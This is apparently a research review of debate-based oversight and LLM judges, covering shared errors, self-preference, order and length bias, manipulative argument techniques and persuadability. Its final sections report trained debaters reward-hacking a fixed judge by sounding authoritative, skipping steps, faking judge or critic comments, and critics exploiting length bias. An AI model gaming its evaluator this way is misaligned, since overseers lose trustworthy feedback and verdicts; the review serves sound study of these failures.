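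Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two collections of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty did not seem to explain this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

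Kim and colleagues found the same trend by another method. On HELM, their regression implies that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. On the Hugging Face data, the rise is smaller, from about 40% to 45%.

Faulty answer keys could account for some of this. When the key is wrong, two good models that both find the true answer count as sharing an error. The effect would be largest for the most accurate models, because they make fewer genuine errors. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't measure how similar today's best models are.

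### Do judges miss the errors they would make themselves?

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favor models similar to themselves. Nine models judged answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, and the correlation between score and CAPA, which measures this similarity, averaged 0.84. Much of the correlation arose because the similar models were also more accurate. After controlling for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

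In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged that Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, was right 71% of the time and that Llama-3.1-70B was right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The judge greatly overrated both models, and this general leniency inflated the scores more than its bias toward its own family did.

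A direct test is to compare a judge's verdicts on questions it can answer with its verdicts on questions it can't. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues did this using human labels for 1,200 model responses, some of them to a new set of finance questions. The judges performed poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, according to *Unpacking the Biases and Challenges of LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of the study by the AI vendor OwnYourAI.

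A judge can still assess an answer to a problem it cannot solve. In Elasky's experiments, a critic helped Gemini 3 Flash judge answers to puzzles that the model could rarely solve. Puzzle answers are easy to test against worked examples, but a judge may have no way to test a claim about accounting rules. A judge that recognizes it has no answer is also in a better position than one that is confident in a wrong answer.

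*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, provides the strongest evidence that judges miss wrong outputs. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and all 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Invalid feedback included incorrect corrections and comments on code that wasn't in the student's program.

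Most judges accepted at least 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, at 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, accuracy made the judges look better than they were. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback would be about 91% accurate, while one that accepted everything would be 92.5% accurate. The first judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) would be only 0.24.

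These judges worked without a debate, and Jain and colleagues did not check whether each judge missed the same errors it had made when writing feedback. General leniency would produce the same figures. A critic can reduce leniency, as one did for the Opus 4.5 judge in Elasky's experiments, but only if the critic notices the error.

Leniency appears to vary widely between tasks. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many cultures, two model judges agreed with human graders almost as well as the humans agreed with one another. The judges were most likely to miss errors made by the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. These rates are far below the 75% in the feedback study.

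### Judges that prefer their own work

Language models tend to favour text they wrote, which researchers call self-preference. A model may favour its own style, or it may miss its own errors because it still lacks the understanding it needed to avoid them.

Someone who can't tell which finding in a report matters most will write a worse report and fail to recognize a better one. Hiding the author's name would not fix either problem. Recent models still fall short as authors, so a lack of understanding could affect their verdicts too. Hong (2026) tested six of them on tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

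More capable models may not be fairer judges. Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that earlier researchers linked the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to whether the judge's own model family wrote it. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that judges favour other models that make similar errors.

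Self-preference may be less of a problem when both debaters are copies of the judge, because both write in the style the judge prefers. But a preference for familiar conclusions still favors the debater arguing for the judge's own answer, since that debater will often use the reasons the judge would have given.

### A judge from another family

The HELM results suggest that choosing a judge from another company would help very little, because models from the same company shared only 2.2 percentage points more of their wrong answers than models from different companies. On the Hugging Face data, choosing a judge with a different company and architecture from the debaters would lower the rate of shared wrong answers from about 54% to 40% for models of average accuracy. That is a useful reduction, but 40% is still three times the rate expected from random guessing.

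*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-397B with three judges from other families: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. All four judged whether a model had taken a side in each of 300 conversations. Any two judges disagreed on 10% to 22% of the verdicts, mostly in ambiguous cases. There was no answer key to show whether switching judges made the verdicts better.

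A better approach is to measure how often the judge and the debaters are wrong on the same questions, using questions with known answers, and then choose a judge with little overlap. The best choice can be a less accurate judge. If the debaters are wrong on 20% of questions, a judge that is wrong on 30% but has independent errors shares their error on 6% of questions. A judge that is wrong on only 20% shares their error on more than 6% if the correlation between its errors and theirs exceeds 0.125. But the less accurate judge would reject more right answers, so the choice depends on which mistake does more harm.

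The case for a judge whose errors differ from the debaters' is stronger when its verdicts will train them, because it can correct mistakes that a similar judge would reinforce. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of small models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model improved more when the two models' errors differed more before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy.

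Neither similarity study involved a debate, and Goel and colleagues list debate as future work. In Elasky's original experiments, every judge came from the same company as its debaters, so the results can't show whether a judge from another company would have caught more of the errors that the critic missed.

### Reference answers

A judge relies much less on its own knowledge when it has a correct answer to compare with the debaters' answers. According to OwnYourAI's summary of *No Free Labels*, human-written references greatly improved judges' agreement with human graders and reduced their tendency to favor their own answers. A reference written by a model could have the same blind spot as the judge and debaters.

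Reference answers cause errors of their own when more than one answer is acceptable. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges are too generous to wrong answers when they have no reference, but can mark down correct answers missing from the reference when it is all they have. In *CulturalRiddles*, judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply labelled correct. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on legal questions with official answers, where a model grader accepted only about 3% of wrong answers but rejected 15% of right ones, some because they were not specific enough.

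A reference may also fail when it contradicts something the judge firmly believes, as often happened with the graders in *Judging Against the Reference*. If the judge believes that lease schedules aren't binding, a lawyer's note saying "no" might not change its verdict.

The larger difficulty is that scalable oversight concerns questions that nobody can reliably answer. Developers can still use questions with known answers to choose a judge and estimate its error rates, provided those questions resemble the ones the judge will later face. But the judge's blind spots may be worst on questions too hard for people to answer, and developers won't detect those blind spots with a test that leaves such questions out.

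### Checks outside the debate

Running a program can settle a dispute without relying on any model's judgment. In the grid-point debate from Elasky's experiments, the gpt-oss critic was wrong about what the proposer's program would print. Running it would have exposed the error.

Running the judge's tests would not have exposed the proposer's error, because the judge took its expected values from the proposer's formula. To find the right values, somebody would have to count the points by a separate method, such as testing every possibility on a small grid. Running a program shows what it does, but models can still share a mistaken idea of what it should do, and a model that writes the tests can build that mistake into them.

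Other kinds of work also need a judge that can inspect the result directly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) includes a design task for which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator. The actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge that saw only the picture could easily have accepted it. The Center built an agent that opens the files in the relevant software, as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

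### Correcting the grades

When the aim is to grade a model and not to settle individual questions, it is possible to correct for a judge's leniency. Jain and colleagues assume that a judge accepts a fixed share $v^+$ of valid outputs and rejects a fixed share $v^-$ of invalid ones. If a share $g$ of a model's outputs are valid, the judge accepts

$$P = g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-)$$

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid outputs and rejects 25% of invalid ones. If it accepts 92% of a new model's outputs, then about 81% of that model's outputs are valid. Jain and colleagues fitted these rates for all 14 judges at once, using human labels for five models. Their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst estimate by a single judge. People spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from the five models that Jain and colleagues added to an earlier dataset.

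Correcting a judge's grades for its known error rates relies on a weak assumption, that those rates stay the same whichever model it grades. Goel et al. and Kim et al. both found that judges are more generous to models that make mistakes similar to their own, so a correction fitted on one group of models may be too small for a model closely related to the judge. Kim et al. recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model separately. Even a perfect correction would fix only a model's average grade and would not identify which accepted answers are wrong.

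## What besides the truth sways a judge?

Presentation can change a judge's verdict even when the evidence stays the same. In a controlled test, people sided with the debater who used manipulative techniques about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean the techniques had no effect. Language models often change their verdict when the two arguments swap order. They also tend to side with the more skilled advocate, although that isn't always a mistake, because the more skilled advocate may have found better reasons.

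### Manipulated detective debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates from four short detective stories with known culprits. One language model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. The judges had not read the story. Each side presented some facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal, and neither was allowed to invent evidence.

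The researchers made one ordinary debate for each story. They then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques, and left the other side's text alone:

- Anchoring changes where earlier information appears in the argument, to exploit people's tendency to stick with a first impression.
- Fallacies include false dilemmas and attacks on an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim.
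- Jargon is technical or legal-sounding language that adds no substance.
- Extra length means a longer argument, with one additional supporting reason.

This produced 64 altered debates and four unaltered ones. Each of the 369 online participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they picked the culprit.

Participants chose the altered side in 58.6% of the altered debates, 8.6 points above an even split (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effect of a single technique ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 points for extra length. Only about 75 people judged each technique, and none of the four effects was statistically significant on its own.

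| Debate | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker altered | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker altered | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half the gap between the last two rows. Compared with the unaltered debates, the first speaker gained nothing from the techniques and the second speaker gained 21 points. The first speaker may already have had nearly as much support as it could get, or four unaltered debates may be too few for a reliable baseline. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular debater would gain.

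The techniques lower accuracy when only the dishonest side uses them and raise it when only the honest side does. Liu and colleagues never altered both sides of the same debate, but in the 2018 proposal both debaters would learn whatever wins. Their techniques might then cancel out or obscure the evidence.

### Debates that had already worked on a model

Liu and colleagues tested each altered debate on six language models before showing it to people. They kept the debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed the other way. Otherwise they regenerated it.

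This probably makes the 8.6-point estimate larger than the effect of typical jargon or padding. The estimate may also include effects unrelated to the techniques. A rewrite can pass the persuasiveness test because it happens to make a point more clearly, and the unaltered debates were not tested this way.

The selection matters less if the question is what a debater could achieve by trying to win, because such a debater would also discard arguments that don't work, as Khan and colleagues' best-of-16 method does. People's verdicts also moved in the direction the models' verdicts had predicted, so a debater could use model judges to find arguments that work on people.

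The models' own verdicts are not independent evidence that the techniques work on models, because the selection rule required at least one of the six verdicts to change in every altered debate. That guaranteed an average shift of at least 17 points in each direction. The models picked the culprit 54% of the time in the unaltered debates, 78% when the culprit's accuser used a technique and 28% when the other side did.

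### Noticing the technique did not make people more accurate

Participants reported a biased argument in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the unaltered ones. Only 30% of those who judged an altered debate correctly identified the altered side. Those who did chose that side less often than those who didn't (48% compared with 63%), but picked the culprit about as often (52% compared with 51%).

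Techniques such as jargon appeared equally often on both sides, so a judge who distrusts jargon will reject some true accusations as well as some false ones. Familiarity with a technique did not help people resist it, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Overall accuracy was only about 52%, so these debates were hard to judge even without manipulation. Style may matter less when the evidence is clearer. In one story, the guest who steals a necklace wears pointed heels that leave marks in thick carpet. Among participants who explained their verdicts on that story, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the rest in 4 of 16. One participant noticed the carpet marks but was more persuaded by the longer argument, which stressed an innocent guest's baggy suit and large pockets.

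A rule to trust physical evidence would not work everywhere. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on such evidence were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who relied on something else.

### The order of the arguments

People in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap could come from an advantage to speaking first or from differences between the stories. Each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the two in which the correct side went first may have been easier.

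A better test shows the judge the same two arguments in both orders. If the judge prefers one argument for its content, it should choose that argument both times. Researchers have known for years that model judges often fail this test. *DIAL* (2026) cites 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues on model judges' biases towards answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own answers.

The order effect now varies widely between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each of 21 model judges departed from choosing the first answer half the time. The departure was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Larger and newer models were generally less biased, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was more biased than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

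The direction of a judge's position bias can change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. When it compared pairs of summaries in both orders in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second both times in 273 cases and whichever came first both times in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second both times in 794 cases and the first both times in one. Penalizing the first answer by a fixed amount would therefore correct GPT-4o-mini's bias on one task and worsen it on the other.

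An average can also hide the effect of argument order. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide legal disputes after reading one argument for each side. GPT-5-nano, set to reason as little as possible, chose the first party 51% of the time, so it seemed almost unbiased. Yet reversing the order changed the winner in 58% of trials, slightly more than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

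Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in only 11% of trials when the order was reversed, and those changes may have been due to chance. When it decided the same cases several times without any arguments, it gave its usual answer about 92% of the time, and two verdicts from such a judge can differ by chance up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15% of the time. Order probably did affect Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed 18% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. It gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments, so chance would account for changes in at most 6% of verdicts.

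Order effects are strongest when two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This is a particular concern in debates, because two capable debaters can make both sides look strong. Swapping the order is also harder in a debate than with two separate answers. If the second speaker replies to the first, researchers have to rerun the debate with the speaking order reversed, which also changes the arguments.

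### Longer answers and more arguments

Swapping the order of two answers cannot reveal a preference for longer ones, because the swap doesn't change their lengths. *Reliability without Validity* instead measures the correlation between verdicts and the difference in length. A positive correlation doesn't prove bias, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

The extra-length condition in the detective study produced the largest of the four estimates, but the longer side also got another reason, which could account for some of that. A cleaner test of length would add words without adding content.

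Suttle and Lillis told the models arguing the legal cases to use no more than 300 words, then counted how many separate points each made. The advocate with more points won 55% to 59% of the time before four Qwen judges, but only 43% to 45% before two versions of Gemini 3 Pro. These counts are rough, since two people who counted the points in 50 arguments got the same number for only one argument. Still, the results suggest that a debater rewarded for winning would learn to write differently for different judges.

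### Preferences that contradict one another

A judge can be inconsistent even if it favours neither position nor length. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this without an answer key. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had each judge compare all 15 pairs of answers in both orders.

Their first measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ when it comes first and $j$ second, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge has $y_{ij} = -y_{ji}$, so for $n$ answers

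$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}]$$

The second measure, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever answer comes first. Its IPI is 0, but no ranking fits its preferences. Reversing its preference between A and C would fix this, which means changing two verdicts, one for each order, so its TOV is 2.

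The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and so were closer in quality. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard (of 30 verdicts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 8.9 |
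| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 6.5 |

The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of nearly a quarter for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on the hard cases. That matches the detailed results for Gemini but not for GPT-5-Chat, which contradicted itself on 44% of the hard pairs. The human scores aren't directly comparable because different people judged the two orders, so some of their inconsistency is disagreement between people.

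Circular preferences like the one among A, B and C explain little of the models' inconsistency, most of which already shows up in the swap test. Every pair that fails that test requires at least one changed verdict, so TOV must be at least 15 times IPI. These failures account for 3.75 of the 4.1 changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, and 6.5 of the 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat.

### Fixing the criteria first

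Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. They call this situational preference. For example, a judge might reward brevity in one comparison and detail in the next.

When the judge wrote its criteria once for each question and used them for every pair, IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so an IPI of 0.40 would fall to about 0.34. Shifting criteria seem to explain some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

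Training models to judge also lowered inconsistency on the hard set in five of six specialised judges, by 21% to 35%, but raised it by 10% in the sixth. This somewhat supports Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that judges lack practice, although even the best specialised judge, with an IPI of 0.44, was still far less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A judge that always picks the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures of consistency if no two answers were equally long. In practice, though, the two are related. Across 13 models tested on 599 questions with known preferences, those that contradicted themselves more also tended to make more errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. A supervisor without an answer key could use a swap test to rule out poor judges, but passing the test would not show that a judge is good.

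### Legal cases with stronger and weaker advocates

Suttle and Lillis measured how much a verdict depends on who makes the argument. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, treating them as questions on which competent experts disagree and no answer is known to be correct.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides of each case. Twenty judges then each read the facts and one argument per side. The judges were ten models or pairs of related models, each tested with more and with less reasoning. The advocates did not reply to each other. They were assigned to sides at random, so an advocate could not keep winning just because it had better cases.

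If two advocates meet $n$ times and win $m_1$ and $m_2$ times, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 72 of 100 trials, persuadability is (72 − 28)/200 = 0.22. A score of 0 means the advocates win equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always wins.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairing, it won 63% to 91% of the time. The lowest scores are partly due to chance, because the formula counts a lead by either advocate and each pair debated only about 100 times before each judge in each version of the experiment. A judge that decided by coin toss would score about 0.04 on average instead of 0, and the lowest average score was 0.08.

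A low score can also mean that the judge cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest scores, even though its verdicts depended heavily on order. To distinguish such judges from those that hold firm, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide a case without arguments and then gave it only GPT-5.1's argument for the other side. GPT-5-nano changed its answer 82% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of its two reasoning allowances, did so 7% of the time.

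Claude Sonnet 4.5, also with its larger allowance, changed its answer in 11% of these tests. It changed in 55% when the prompt also contained its original answer, followed by the opposing argument as a user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Sycophancy largely disappears when the judge hears two advocates, because there is no single user's opinion to agree with. This may be another reason a judge is easier to mislead in consultancy than in debate.

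### What made the stronger arguments persuasive

The legal content mattered, at least a little. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o argue against itself and gave one copy a summary of the arguments that the lawyers had made in the real case. That copy won 56% to 68% of the time before four judges. GPT-5.1 benefited less from such a summary, winning 51% to 59% of the time with it, perhaps because it could already find most of the arguments.

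However, the summaries hardly reduced the gap between strong and weak advocates, so better knowledge of the arguments cannot explain most of it. GPT-5.1 may have chosen better from the same points, reasoned from them more carefully or written more convincingly. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

Arguments based mainly on the wording of a law won more often than those based mainly on its purpose. Advocates may turn to a law's purpose when the wording is against them, and then lose because their position is weak, so citing the wording instead wouldn't necessarily help them.

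Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments for the same side. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, not much better than chance. Like the model judges, both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The model judges may have been responding to something the graduates did not value, but the graduates' low agreement makes them a weak standard for evaluating the model judges.

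### When persuadability is a fault

Debate is pointless if no argument can move the judge. Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, that judges should be open to persuasion. He objected to judges that a skilled advocate can sway too easily, because their verdicts are unstable and favour whoever can afford the best advocate.

A judge has done its job if a stronger advocate wins by finding a relevant precedent that its opponent missed, but it has failed if the advocate wins by sounding more confident. These cases are hard to tell apart because the persuadability score would be the same in both.

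An answer key helps identify what sways a judge, as an example with two hypothetical judges shows. In this example, the better advocate argues the honest side in half the debates and the dishonest side in the other half.

| | Judge right when the honest advocate is better | Judge right when the dishonest advocate is better | Overall accuracy | Better advocate wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
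| Second judge | 65% | 35% | 50% | 65% |

Both judges have a persuadability of 0.15, but the first usually finds the truth even when the better advocate argues against it, while the second responds only to the advocate's skill. Suttle and Lillis could not make this comparison because they deliberately chose cases without a known answer. Their results show that the advocate's identity affects verdicts, but do not show how many verdicts were wrong.

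Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made a model judge more accurate. The legal results don't contradict this, because each of those debaters argued against a copy of itself. A supervisor should worry about a judge's persuadability mainly when the dishonest side has the better advocate, or when false answers are easier to argue for than true ones.

### Ratings of debate speeches

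Some of what persuades model judges also persuades people. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models rate 631 opening speeches on controversial topics. Each speech already had ratings from 15 people, who had said on a five-point scale whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

The larger models ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. But the stronger models gave lower scores overall, especially to older machine-written speeches. Qwen 2.5 72B gave speeches by human experts about 4 out of 5, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings.

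Five of the judges that agreed best with people rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. People did not rate the new speeches, so this does not show that GPT-4.1 was better. Its speeches had neat paragraphs and a clear structure, while the experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings. Judges that reward tidy writing would favour GPT-4.1 even if its arguments were no stronger.

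The ratings measure the quality of a speech, not the truth of its conclusion. A judge could match people perfectly on this task and still pick the wrong side of a factual debate. The speeches were also all openings, so the study did not test whether a judge notices a successful rebuttal.

### A firm verdict on an open question

Asking a model to judge can also make it take a side it would not otherwise take. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models answered some questions directly, compared written cases for each side, and judged debates. They could always choose a neutral answer or a tie.

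On controversial questions, neutral responses fell by 79 to 96 percentage points when the models compared two written cases instead of answering directly, and by 35 to 75 points when they judged debates. Results differed for some other kinds of question. For example, when choosing between two possible explanations of an event, both Llama models were more neutral after a debate than when they answered directly.

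A tie differs slightly from a neutral answer, because a model can consistently treat a question as open and still judge that one side argued it better. The drop in neutrality therefore doesn't prove that the model's position on the question changed. But a supervisor who sees only the verdict can wrongly take a preference for one side's argument as a judgment that its conclusion is true.

The rate of ties depended much more on the judge than on the debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, regardless of which of the five models argued. Radharapu and colleagues infer that judges tend to keep their initial stance. Stable rates of ties are only indirect evidence for this, because a judge could declare the same number of ties and still pick different winners.

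If verdicts serve as rewards, a judge that rarely declares a tie will reward one side even when the evidence supports neither. Giving the judge the option of a tie was not enough to prevent this. A developer could include questions with no settled answer in the judge's tests and check whether it can recognise that they are unsettled after reading two confident arguments.

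## What happens to the judge when debaters are trained to win?

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, debaters learn to make whatever arguments the judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. A critic can limit this. In an experiment that Google DeepMind published in August 2026, the judge's verdicts stayed informative during training only when a critic was included. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, so the researchers had to restrict how much it could write.

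Most of the debaters in earlier experiments weren't trained to win, so they exploited the judge's weaknesses only by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each update makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose the judge of the lease debate tends to believe any argument that cites three clauses. An untrained debater might cite three clauses one time in ten. After thousands of rewarded attempts, it would do so nearly every time, whether or not the clauses were relevant. An error that was rare when the researchers tested the judge would then affect most of its verdicts.

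Khan and colleagues chose the best of 16 drafts, a method that only selects from what the model would already write. But training can make a model often behave in ways that the original model almost never did.

### Small debaters and a fixed judge, 2024

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes the first experiment in which training debaters to win made a judge more accurate. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and they argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. The researchers had trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on earlier verdicts about debates and consultancies, and they left it unchanged while training the debaters. At each turn in training, the debater wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers played out the debate from each version and trained the debater towards the one that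 left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

The debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from the same training run rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy on 433 new questions rose by four percentage points. Consultants given the same kind of training also became more convincing. The judge accepted their answers about half the time, up from 36%, but its accuracy did not improve.

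After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. The researchers also showed the speeches to an untrained GPT-4o judge. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters but 0.51 for the consultants, so the consultants had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

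This was a fairly easy test. When the judge can't see the story, quoting more of it helps a debater win and also helps the judge, so the judge's preferences did little harm. Judges were just as accurate after a single turn, so rebuttal contributed little. The debaters were also small models, and their training was short. In an earlier attempt in 2023, Anthropic trained the judge alongside the debaters but did not significantly raise judge accuracy.

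### A Gemini model trained with and without a critic

In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with no hidden text, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

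In the baseline, the model wrote a solution as the proposer, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played the critic and wrote an objection before the judge decided. The proposer and the critic split the reward in proportion to the judge's eight votes. A third version rewarded the proposer whenever its answer matched the official one, to show roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback. The first two versions used official answers only to measure the results.

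Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC, which measures how well its verdicts match the truth, fell steadily. The proposer had learned several ways of getting wrong answers accepted, such as sounding authoritative, skipping steps and declaring the problem flawed. It also wrote fake comments from the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, although the judge had not changed.

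With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Official answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or 45%.

Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, and they are probably right. They found each peak by checking the official answers, and a developer without those answers would train past the peak without noticing.

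The two-point difference is also less certain than it looks. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but the researchers acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They had three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with official answers.

To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. So at any given step, the proposer had been under less pressure to fool the judge than in the baseline, and some of the stability may come from that. Still, the training seems to have levelled off. When the researchers matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier or later in training, neither side clearly improved after about 40% of the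 run.

### Tricks carry over to new problems

Models usually score better on the problems they trained on than on new ones. Kenton and colleagues found that this gap in reward was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from official answers. The contrast grew when they trained on only a fifth of the problems.

Their explanation is that a weakness in the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique works only on some, so learning to persuade the judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics. If so, even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach the model a habit that it uses everywhere. Systematic errors by the judge are dangerous because the model can learn to exploit them, whereas random errors add noise to the reward.

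Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge was shown two solutions and asked for the better one, it was exploited faster because it chose on grounds other than correctness. Requiring the proposer to write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse than in the baseline.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards longer text, and the critic had learned to exploit this. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, not counting the critic's hidden reasoning, and deducted reward for going over. Training went similarly at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

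In a commentary on the study, Kenton and colleagues say the critic has an advantage because it goes second. The critic can tailor its objection to the solution it sees, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any objection. They accept some of this imbalance because after training they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. On this view, it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers.

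The word limit has a drawback, though, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain. When the critic cannot explain an error, the judge is left to accept a wrong answer. The researchers expect debate training with current models to lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters.

Even with the limit, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems, though it also often pointed to steps that the proposer had skipped. Early in training it frequently conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Training produced the same behaviour whether its instructions were to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against every solution, because the critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected the proposer's answer.

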